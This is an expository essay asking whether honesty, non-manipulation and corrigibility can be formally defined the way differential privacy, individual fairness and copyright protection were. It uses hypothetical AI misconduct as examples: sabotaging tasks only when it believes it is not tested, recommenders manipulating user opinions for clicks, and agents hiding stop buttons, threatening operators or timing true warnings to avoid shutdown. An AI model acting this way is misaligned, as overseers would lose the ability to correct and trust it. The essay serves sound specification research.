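# Whether honesty, non-manipulation and corrigibility can be formally defined the way privacy was

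## What does differential privacy promise, and what would it mean to copy it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on programs that compute statistics from personal data. A program that meets it produces any given result with almost the same probability whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea in 2006. *Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) begins its introduction with the words "Differential privacy has won." According to NIST, the US standards agency, users of differential privacy include the Census Bureau and large technology companies.

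Few people would have picked privacy as a concept ready to be formally defined. Earlier safeguards were designed case by case and kept failing. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork recalls that a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymized" insurance data, from which names had been deleted, by matching birth date, sex and zip code against the voter roll.

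Developers of AI systems face a similar gap between a word and a test for it. They want a system to be honest, to avoid manipulating its users, and to accept correction and shutdown, which is called corrigibility. So far they mostly describe these properties in prose. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents guidelines under which the company's models should help users make their own decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of principles. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether a model conforms to such a document.

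Measurements of this sort cover only the prompts somebody thought to try, whereas a proof of differential privacy applies to every dataset and every output. The proof still holds if someone later processes the output in ways the designers never imagined. Comparable proofs for honesty, non-manipulation and corrigibility would be very valuable, but they need definitions precise enough to support them.

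### The definition, part by part

Picture a trusted server that holds a database. An analyst sends a question, and a program M, which may flip coins, sends back an answer. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring inputs are pairs of inputs on which M must behave almost alike. For privacy, they are datasets that differ in one person's data. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, an update of the 2006 paper) defines two datasets as neighbours if one consists of the other plus one person's data. Another version keeps the number of people fixed and changes one person's entries. This suits a census, where people's answers are secret but their participation is not.

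The inequality has to hold for every such pair, including a town with one billionaire and the same town without the billionaire, so it protects outliers. It also protects people regardless of what the attacker already knows. Blanc and colleagues point out that an attacker may know every record in the file except one and still learn almost nothing about the last.

S can be any set of outputs, such as all counts above 100, or all answers that would lead an insurer to turn down an applicant named Alice. Because the inequality holds for every S, nobody has to list in advance the harms a leak might cause.

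The factor e^ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so (leaving δ aside) no output becomes more than about 10.5 per cent more likely because one person joined the dataset. The datasets x and x′ are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. Dwork thinks of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3, and regards the choice as a social question.

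Differential privacy limits the ratio of the probabilities, although limiting the difference would be simpler. Dwork and colleagues explain why with a deliberately bad program, which publishes each person's complete record with some small probability and otherwise withholds it. Adding Alice to the file changes the output probabilities by only that small amount, so the program would satisfy a limit on differences. Yet with enough people in the file, a typical run publishes somebody's complete record. A limit on the ratio rules the program out, because an output that contains Alice's record has probability zero when she is absent and more than zero when she is present, and no finite ε allows that. Dwork and colleagues call the thinking behind such a program a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable.

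*A glossary of differential privacy terms* explains the slack δ as the largest probability with which the privacy loss can be infinite. This is why the advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the file. With a million people and δ = 1/1,000, a program that publishes each person's complete record with probability 1/1,000 would pass even at ε = 0, and it would publish about a thousand records per run.

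All the probabilities in the inequality come from M's own coin flips, and the definition requires no assumption about how the data arose. A program without randomness therefore cannot meet the definition unless it ignores its input.

### Two coins and a survey

Social scientists had a differentially private algorithm, called randomized response, four decades before anyone defined differential privacy. It goes back to Warner's 1965 work on surveys about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Suppose the question is "Have you ever cheated on your taxes?" Each respondent flips a fair coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

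Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3 for "yes" and 1/3 for "no", so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A "yes" doesn't prove that a person cheated, but the survey can still estimate how many people did. If a fraction p of the respondents have cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 people give an estimate of p = 0.3.

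If we ask everybody twice, with fresh coins, the cheat says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and the other respondent with probability 1/16, a ratio of 9. No pair of answers is more revealing (one "yes" and one "no" have a ratio of 1 and reveal nothing). The ε for the two answers together is therefore ln 9 = 2 ln 3, the sum of the ε for each answer.

The general rule is called composition. If two algorithms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ are run on the same people's data with independent randomness, together they are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, because their probabilities multiply and so do the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. The rule holds even if the analyst picks the second question after seeing the first answer. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients. Each runs its own ε-private analysis without needing to know about the other, and a patient of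 both still has a guarantee of 2ε.

Privacy loss still accumulates under composition. Asking the tax question ten times raises the factor to 3^10 = 59,049, which leaves respondents with no useful protection. But the keeper of the data can predict this loss, set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when it is reached. If the keeper tolerates a small δ, the total can grow more slowly than the number of analyses.

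Exact answers can reveal one person's data even when each question looks harmless and concerns a large group. Dwork gives the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait. A differentially private server would add random noise to each count. Because one person can change a count by at most 1, noise of around 1/ε is enough, regardless of the database's size.

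Post-processing is any further computation on an output that does not look at the original input again. It cannot weaken the guarantee, and the proof takes two lines. Let g be the further computation, T any set of its results, and S the set of all outputs of M that g turns into something in T. Then

Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ T] + δ.

If g makes its own random choices, the argument holds for each possible outcome, and therefore for the average. But g must not use the protected input except through the outputs it is given. *SafeTab-H* (2025), which describes the method behind some detailed tables from the 2020 US census, states this condition as handling the outputs "without reference to the protected inputs". Within that limit, a statistician can round the noisy counts, replace negative ones with zero or feed them to any model without a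 new proof.

### What the definition leaves out

A differentially private study can still leave people worse off. Suppose one shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, and an insurer responds by raising premiums for smokers, including Alice. The definition allows this harm because the study would have shown the same thing without her. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example and regard learning such facts as the purpose of many studies. The guarantee covers only the extra risk that Alice takes on by participating.

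In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more natural guarantee, that anything one can learn about a person from a statistical database, one should be able to learn without it. Dwork explains why no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose somebody knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even if Turing isn't in it. A theorem extends the point to essentially any notion of a privacy breach. So Dwork and colleagues fell back on comparing two runs of the same program, one with a person's data and one without, rather than what an attacker knows before and after seeing the database.

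That is much less than people usually mean by privacy, but one can prove it. A definition of honesty built the same way would probably also leave out part of what the word means, and it would matter a lot which part.

Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. If ε is far smaller than 1/n, the output hardly depends on the data and is useless, so some loss of privacy is unavoidable. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites results from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where the best ordinary model reaches around 90 per cent accuracy and a differentially private one at ε = 8 reaches 39.2 per cent. Even ε = 8 seems a weak guarantee, since e^8 is nearly 3,000. Cyffers replies that the same ε means different things in different settings. For example, if respondents report one of 3,790 emoji instead of "yes" or "no", and give the true one three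 times in four, as in the coin survey, ε is about 9.3. The number therefore needs interpreting, and no value of it settles whether a use of data suits the setting in which people gave it.

### Five features worth copying

The definition of differential privacy is useful mostly because of five features, and a candidate definition of honesty, non-manipulation or corrigibility can have some of them without having all five.

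1. It is a condition on the algorithm and not on one output. Nobody can inspect a single "yes" on a survey form and see whether the survey was private. What counts is how likely the same answer would have been had the truth been different.
2. It holds in the worst case over inputs. The billionaire gets the same guarantee as everybody else, and the guarantee does not lapse when the data turn out to be unusual.
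3. It has a numerical parameter. People who disagree about how much privacy is enough can disagree about ε, and engineers can trade it against accuracy.
4. It composes. Separate guarantees add up to a weaker joint guarantee of known size. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires that each person in a published table look the same as at least k − 1 others; Cyffers notes that applying it twice to the same data can single a person out.
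5. It survives post-processing. Honesty is in obvious trouble here, since anyone can cut a truthful report down to a misleading one.

Cyffers considers composition and post-processing so central that anyone who proposes a rival measure of privacy should have to discuss them. A result by Blanc and colleagues gives this view some mathematical support. They start from four demands on a measure of privacy. Reordering or relabelling the data must not reduce privacy. A private algorithm must not reveal nearly the whole dataset. When algorithms are combined, the privacy loss must grow more slowly than the number of algorithms. And more data must make proportionally more privacy possible. They prove that any measure that meets all four demands is equivalent to differential privacy, up to a polynomial increase in the amount of data. The result fails if any one of the four is dropped. The definition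 is therefore less arbitrary than its formula looks. If a short list of reasonable demands singled out a definition of honesty in the same way, that would be strong evidence for the definition.

### The three properties in plain words

A formal definition of honesty has to include something that represents what the speaker believes. Suppose a man is selling a car with a gearbox that slips, and the buyer asks about the gearbox. If he knows about the problem and says the gearbox works perfectly, he is lying. If he tries to stop the questions by saying, truthfully, that the car passed its inspection last month, most people would call that dishonest too. But if he has never noticed the slipping and says the gearbox works perfectly, his statement is false but he is still being honest. To be honest, he must avoid deception, which means leading someone to a false belief that the speaker does not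 share, whether through false statements or true ones. (Definitions differ on whether deception requires intent.) For a language model, it is far from clear what would represent the speaker's beliefs.

Manipulation is influence on belief or choice that is wrong in how it works, for instance by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to offer her, so he makes her feel guilty. He neither forces her nor persuades her with an argument. The guilt trip is a standard case of manipulation, although the entry adds that it might not be if Tonya's plan were seriously immoral. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four ingredients (incentives, intent, covertness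 and harm) and finds no consensus on how to combine them. Its main concern is that systems may learn to manipulate without any designer wanting it, because manipulation is rewarded with clicks or approval.

If a homeowner tells a corrigible painter to stop halfway through a kitchen, the painter stops, however sure he is that the owner will love the colour. He doesn't lock the door to keep the owner out, or choose an ugly colour so that he'll be told to stop and get the afternoon off. If he has hired a helper, the helper stops too. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "corrigibility" for AI. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced in *New paper* (2014) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers see as a correction, even though a rational agent would by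 default have reasons to resist. Nayebi (2026) explains that corrigibility is attractive because it requires much less than writing down all of human value. The system only has to remain open to correction when it goes wrong.

Honesty, non-manipulation and corrigibility overlap. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal, uses "corrigible" only for agents with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. On that reading, a definition of corrigibility is incomplete unless it also covers honesty and non-manipulation.

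They also share a difficulty that the tax survey did not have. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must satisfy, together with a model of the world. For differential privacy, that model contains only a dataset, a program and its output. The buyer's belief about the gearbox, Tonya's guilt and the owner's attempt to stop the work all lie outside the program, so a specification that mentions them must include how the program's outputs affect them.

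### Drawing what a decision affects

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this purpose. These graphs of decision problems show what an agent's decisions affect and which of those effects earn it a reward. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximize the utility nodes, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

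One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. The decision is whether to show a user a political or apolitical post. The post may change the user's opinion, which is a structure node. The utility is clicks, which depend on both the post and the opinion, so the diagram has a path from post to opinion to clicks and a direct arrow from post to clicks.

Suppose a political post stirs the user up and an apolitical one leaves the user calm. The user clicks on a political post with probability 0.5 when stirred up and 0.3 when calm, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.2 in either state. A system that maximises clicks will show the political post, which gets a click with probability 0.5.

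An intervention sets a variable by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves all the other mechanisms running. Here, the intervention written do(post = apolitical) results in a calm user and a click probability of 0.2. Looking up past users who received apolitical posts could give a different result, because the system may have picked those users for their lack of interest in politics.

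A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to this same user, in the same circumstances, if something had been different. Everitt and colleagues need nested counterfactuals. Suppose the user sees the political post but holds the opinion that an apolitical post would have left them with. Nobody could stage this with a real person, but in the model the probability of a click is then 0.3. The system achieves 0.5, so the other 0.2 comes from the political post's effect on the user's opinion.

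If a substitution like this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the variable, here the user's opinion. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node, and one can check for this path without any numbers. Carroll and colleagues note that too little data or training may keep the system from acting on the incentive, and that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows to draw.

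Differential privacy also compares an actual run with a hypothetical one, but the comparison is much easier to make. Whoever proves the guarantee has the program and can work out both probabilities. With the recommender, part of the mechanism is in the user's head, and somebody has to estimate it. The recommender also leaves open the choice of baseline, the counterfactual situation with which one compares a system's influence. Differential privacy compares a file that includes Alice with the same file without her. The recommender example used an apolitical post as its baseline, but it could have used no recommender at all, and then the share of clicks that comes from changing the user's opinion might not have been 0.2.

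## How did similar definitions of fairness and copyright protection fare?

Computer scientists have tried to define at least two other contested values the way they defined privacy. Dwork and several co-authors proposed a definition of fairness in 2011, and another group proposed one of copyright protection in 2023. Both definitions are short inequalities about probabilities, and both groups had to decide what to compare an algorithm's behaviour with, as with the recommender.

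### Similar people, similar chances

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of an advertising network that sorts website visitors into groups so that a bank can choose which credit card to show them. The bank might use these groups to steer members of a minority towards worse cards. Requiring that the minority's share of the good offers match its share of the population would not guarantee fair treatment, because a bank could meet that requirement while deliberately picking the wrong members of the minority, such as those least able to repay.

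Dwork and colleagues instead require that similar people be treated similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the various decisions about person x. A metric d gives every pair of people a distance, which represents how different they are for the task at hand. M is individually fair if, for every pair x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two possible decisions, D can simply be the difference between two people's chances of a "yes". If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 per cent. A strict cut-off score fails the test, because applicants just above and just below it are almost alike and get opposite answers. Within the limits of the condition, the bank can choose whatever rule suits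 it best.

Differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness in which datasets replace people, the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records that differ, and D compares probabilities by their ratio. Like differential privacy, individual fairness still holds after post-processing. But anyone can find the distance between two datasets by counting the records that differ, whereas the distance between two loan applicants depends on what ought to matter for a loan.

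Suppose two applicants differ only in their neighbourhood. If the metric ignores neighbourhoods, the bank must give them the same chance of approval. But if it places neighbourhoods far apart, the bank can turn down a whole district and still prove that it meets the definition of fairness. At the extremes, setting every distance to 0 forces the bank to give all applicants the same chance, while setting every distance to 1 leaves it unconstrained. The inequality is the same in all these cases, so all of the moral judgements are made in choosing the metric.

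Dwork and colleagues describe access to a metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the metric to be public and open to dispute, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose it. Their mathematics works equally well with a bad metric. They note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect adjusts the metric. Much of the disagreement about fair admissions is over whether colleges should do this.

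Fifteen years later, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still describes the missing metric as the main obstacle to wide use of individual fairness, even in medicine. It proposes learning the metric from answers to queries, using statistical models designed for comparisons. That might make a metric much easier to obtain, but I expect it to reflect the judgement of whoever answers the queries.

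### Fair parts, unfair whole

Even with a good metric, individual fairness does not compose. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) consider a web page with one advertising slot and two advertisers competing for it, one offering jobs and the other household goods.

Here is their example with numbers. Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Ann has just moved house and Beth hasn't, so their distance as buyers of household goods is 0.8. The goods advertiser bids for Ann with probability 0.9 and for Beth with probability 0.1. Both advertisers are fair by the metric for their own task. But suppose the goods advertiser pays more and wins whenever both bid. Ann then sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08 and Beth sees it with probability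 (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72, although the job metric allows no difference between them.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for settling rival bids would not remove the problem. For any such rule and any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, some fair classifiers become unfair when combined. Their repair is to pick the advertiser at random before looking at the visitor and let only that advertiser decide. With a fair coin, Ann and Beth would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. The advertising space would also be empty more often (for Beth, 55 per cent of the time instead of 18). Whoever runs the page would have to arrange the random choice, whereas the two hospitals with overlapping patients needed no coordinator.

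Fair decisions can combine into an unfair result even when they all concern a single task. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college admits the stronger one with probability 0.2 and the weaker one with probability 0.1. If both apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are about 0.67 and 0.41, a gap of 0.26. Selection in stages can be worse. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer, and find that even two fair stages can produce an arbitrarily unfair result.

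### A model that never saw the work

The copyright definition starts from US law, under which someone who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that had no access. For each protected work C, they assume a "safe" model, safe_C, trained without C. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

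p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The same limit then applies to the total probability of all outputs that resemble C. If the safe model would produce something like a given page of a novel with probability 2^−300, and k is 20, then p does so with probability at most 2^−280.

This definition is weaker than differential privacy in ways that suit copyright. It limits only increases in probability. It applies only to the model's outputs, so the weights could contain the entire training set. And k can be fairly large, because a few leaked bits are hardly enough to copy a poem, though they may be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

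Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such models. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Neither model outputs the other's text, so the smaller probability is zero for both texts and the combined model never produces either. It meets the condition with k = 1. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the technique to unsafe outputs in general.

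### Too strict and too lenient

The sharpest disagreement was about how relevant the comparison is to copyright. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the comparison is too strict because copyright law lets authors draw heavily on protected works, and often encourages them to. Anyone may reuse a work's ideas and facts, and parody can be lawful even when it uses protected expression. The US Supreme Court accepted this defence when the rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A model that had never encountered the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a near access-free model would be very unlikely to write it too.

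Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that the condition has to hold against the safe models for all protected works at once. Even if one safe model was trained on the song and uses only what the law allows, the condition blocks the parody if any other safe model was not trained on the song, because the parody is improbable under that model. Every safe model would therefore have to use the song in the permitted way, and someone would first have to define which uses are permitted.

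The definition can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph can still reproduce what is original in the photograph, and would wrongly pass as safe. Vyas and colleagues foresaw this kind of problem and suggested leaving out related works together, but that requires someone to determine which works are related.

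Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts most of this but denies that it defeats the project. On this view, a formula shouldn't replace copyright law, and a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement would be useful even if it ruled out some lawful outputs. It would not be useful if it allowed infringing ones. I find this persuasive for a user who wants protection from lawsuits, though less so for a law meant to encourage new work.

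### Copying that the definition allows

Cohen then proves that near access-freeness is too lenient to prevent the copying it was meant to prevent. In the proof, a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. A second model answers the prompt "17" with the 17th bit of its training data, and likewise for every other number. The second model gives probability 1 to an answer that has probability 1/2 under the safe model, so it meets the condition with k = 1. Yet a user who asks for each bit in turn gets the whole training set verbatim.

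Reducing k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the second model can still give the correct bit with probability about 0.536, so a user can ask a few thousand times and take the majority answer. The definition limits what each prompt reveals but not the number of prompts. Differentially private training would avoid this problem because its guarantee covers the trained model itself, and all later prompting is post-processing.

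Cohen's other example needs only one prompt. It applies the data-splitting method to a training procedure that makes each model look up the prompt in an index of ideas and recite the matching work. When someone asks for rhyming advice about proceeding in life, the model trained on the half containing Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* recites it with probability 1. The other model gives that text a tiny probability, as it does every text. For every other output, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero, so after rescaling, the combined model recites the book with certainty. The theorem behind the method still holds, but its k varies with the prompt, and for this prompt k is so large that the guarantee gives no protection.

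These models are contrived, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may protect well in many ordinary uses. But a definition meant to support proofs should exclude both models, because with either one, a user who knows none of the protected wording ends up with a copy.

### Protecting the careful user

No model can prevent copying by a user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back. Cohen therefore proposes to protect only "blameless" users, and borrows the test from clean-room engineering, in which a team builds a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. A user is β-blameless if, for every work C, they would have at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar to C when using a model trained on the real model's data minus C and everything derived from it. (The full definition also covers works that were never in the data.) A training method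 is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying when using the real model. This definition applies to what the user finally produces, so it covers any number of prompts.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean in this sense if no protected work has more than one item in the data that derives from it, counting the work itself. With N protected works behind the data, the guarantee is

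κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

For ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 per cent risk of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion. This is just about possible, since Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. A novelist who wants the risk below one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10^−17, which is far below that range, and would probably have to write without the model.

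Cleaning the data to this standard seems feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for a large language model's training data. The assumption about users is stranger, because it requires that people who have read protected books all their lives can avoid echoing them. Cohen concedes that blamelessness is "not checkable, not even by the user", and defends the assumption mainly by introspection: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it."

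### Choosing the safe model

Engineers still use near access-freeness. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe model trained only on openly licensed text and lets a stronger model shift its choice of each next word, within a limit. This closed up to 75 per cent of the gap in measured copying between the two models, and the resulting text was nearly as fluent as the stronger model's.

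The formal guarantee is much less impressive. As Vijayavallabh explains in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026), a budget no longer rules out a passage once it reaches the passage's "surprisal", the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model. If the safe model gives a passage probability e^−160, a budget of 160 lets the combined model output it every time. A surprisal of 160 is roughly the median for the 50-token stretches of protected books that Vijayavallabh tested (a token is a word or part of one). At the setting He and colleagues used, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600, and the guarantee ruled out none of the 758 passages in the test.

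Vijayavallabh gets a far tighter guarantee by drawing several answers from the safe model and serving the best one. With 64 draws, no output can be more than 64 times as likely as it is under the safe model. But the answers are only as good as the safe model's. The largest openly licensed model to pass the vetting was far less capable than frontier models, and Vijayavallabh does not know where a better one would come from.

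The comparison itself is also open to dispute. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) defines an output as infringing a work only if a model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. As more works become available, a model has more ways to generate any given output, and fewer works remain indispensable. An author could therefore lose protection because other people produced more works.

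Fairness and copyright protection both got precise definitions, which made it possible to prove results that could not have been proved from the ordinary meanings of the words. For example, advertisers who are each fair can together produce an unfair page, and a near access-free model can still recite its training data. But the definitions did not settle what counts as fair or as copying. Much of the original disagreement has moved to the questions of which applicants are alike and which model counts as safe.

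## Can security definitions based on comparing two runs express alignment properties?

Differential privacy, individual fairness and near access-freeness all compare two cases and require nearly the same outcome in both. Computer security had a definition of this kind long before any of them. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the condition that what one party does or knows does not affect what another party observes.

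Suppose Hannah, who works with secret files, and Leo, who has no clearance, share a computer with a 100-gigabyte disk. Hannah saves 80 gigabytes. Leo then tries to save 30 and gets an error message because only 20 are left. He has learned something about what Hannah is doing without seeing any of her files. Noninterference requires that Leo's screen look exactly the same if Hannah's commands are deleted from the list of everything the two of them typed and the rest are run again. This computer fails the test because Leo's file would fit in the second run. Giving each user a fixed 50 gigabytes would close the leak.

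The condition must hold for every possible list of commands, so it is a worst-case guarantee, like differential privacy. But it has no ε and allows no difference.

### One run or several

Hannah's leak can be found only by comparing one session with another. A single log in which Leo's save fails could also come from a secure computer that gives Leo 25 gigabytes whatever Hannah does.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) built a general theory around this observation in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every run is in the set. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, so checking a single run may not be enough to tell whether it holds. All the information-flow policies Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties and not trace properties.

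Alignment properties fall on both sides of this line:

| Property | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Never states a falsehood | One run with a false statement in it |
| Never disables its own off switch | One run in which it does |
| Gives the same answer whatever the user hopes to hear | Two runs that differ only in the user's hopes |
| Behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested | Two runs that differ only in that belief |
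| Averages at most one false answer in a hundred over all runs | No finite number of runs, strictly speaking, since later runs could bring the average down |

The first property is simple in form, but it differs from honesty because the car seller who had never noticed the slipping gearbox would violate it without being dishonest. A one-run definition of honesty would need a record of the speaker's beliefs as well as the statements. Without that record, an investigator might compare what the system says when it could gain from lying with what it says when it couldn't, which takes two runs.

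The property about testing has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares pairs of situations instead of neighbouring datasets. Choosing the pairs is hard because real tests differ from real use in many ways besides the system's belief about whether it is being tested, and an investigator can't set that belief directly. The property also doesn't require the behaviour to be good, so a system that sabotages its work equally in tests and in real use satisfies it.

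Two-run conditions are not especially hard to check in a small system. Clarkson and Schneider show that one can run two copies of the system side by side, treat the pair as a single larger system, and check an ordinary one-run property of that system. Some conditions are more complicated, such as "for any two runs there is a third that combines them". According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023), each further switch between "for all" and "there is" exponentially increases the computation needed.

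### Systems that behave differently each time

Goguen and Meseguer assumed that a system's inputs fully determine its outputs, which isn't true of a language model that picks its words at random. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, illustrate the problem with software for managing a scientific conference. A reviewer may see the reviews and decisions for her own papers but not for anyone else's. If the editor always follows the most favourable review, noninterference holds. If the editor picks arbitrarily among a paper's reviews, two runs with the same reviews can end in different decisions. Macedo and Pacheco's tool reports this as a violation, even though the editor has used no secret information.

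A looser condition, generalized noninterference, requires only that whatever the reviewer sees is compatible with every possible set of secret inputs. The arbitrary editor satisfies it, but an editor who also takes other papers' reviews into account violates it.

Comparing only which outcomes are possible seems much too loose for AI systems. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand when it believes it is being tested, and 999 in a thousand when it doesn't. The possible outcomes are the same in both situations, so the model passes. If a developer makes the model always choose its most likely action, it will never sabotage tasks it believes are tests and will always sabotage the rest. Clarkson and Schneider describe the same weakness with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but a version that always takes the third option reveals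 it.

A useful definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Probabilistic noninterference requires the distribution of what the observer sees to be the same in both cases.

### A stop button that nobody can influence

One requirement of full definitions of corrigibility is that the agent must not interfere with its operator's use of the stop button. Expressed as noninterference, this requirement would mean that the agent's actions make no difference to whether the operator presses the button. This rules out hiding the button, threatening the operator or talking her out of using it. It also rules out provoking her into pressing it, like the painter who chooses an ugly colour in order to be sent home.

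But suppose an agent that controls a town's water treatment finds that it has misread a sensor and added too much chlorine. It warns the operator, who presses the button. She would not have pressed it without the warning, so the warning violates the condition. If the agent says nothing and she presses the button because she smells the chlorine, that also violates the condition, because the agent's dosing caused her to press it. The condition holds only if the operator ignores everything the agent does, and then she cannot use the button to correct it.

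Security engineers have the same problem with passwords. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) notes that even a password checker violates noninterference, since its response shows whether a guess matches the secret. The usual remedy is declassification, in which a policy lists what the system may release. In an example from *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025), a phone app may send the user's region to a server but not the exact location. For the stop button, the list of permitted channels might include alarms, a log of the agent's actions, and answers to the operator's questions.

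An agent could still misuse a permitted channel. It could send only true warnings, yet choose which ones to send, and when, so as to stay switched on. Cecchetti is concerned with this kind of control. Code from an untrusted developer could make the map app hang on purpose at certain locations, so that the server would learn something from the silence. Robust declassification, which Cecchetti extends to such cases, limits how far an attacker can influence what a system releases. The equivalent for the water plant would be a fixed rule, such as an alarm at a certain chlorine level, that leaves the agent no discretion. Such a rule only works for faults somebody has foreseen, and warnings are probably most useful for the faults nobody has.

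### Measuring the leak

*Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) compares noninterference with Dalenius's requirement that a database reveal nothing new about anyone. Both were too strong to meet in practice. Security researchers responded by measuring how much a system leaks, an approach called quantitative information flow.

One common measure, min-entropy leakage, applies to an attacker who gets a single guess at the secret. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output increases the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. In the tax survey from earlier, suppose half of the respondents have cheated. Before hearing Alice's answer, an attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2. Afterwards, the best strategy is to believe the answer, which is right with probability 3/4. The leakage is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits.

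Alvim and colleagues prove that ε-differential privacy limits this leakage. For u people, each with one of v possible values, it is at most

u · log₂( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

With one person, two values and ε = ln 3, the formula gives a limit of log₂(6/4) bits, which is exactly how much the survey leaks. At ε = 0, the limit is zero bits.

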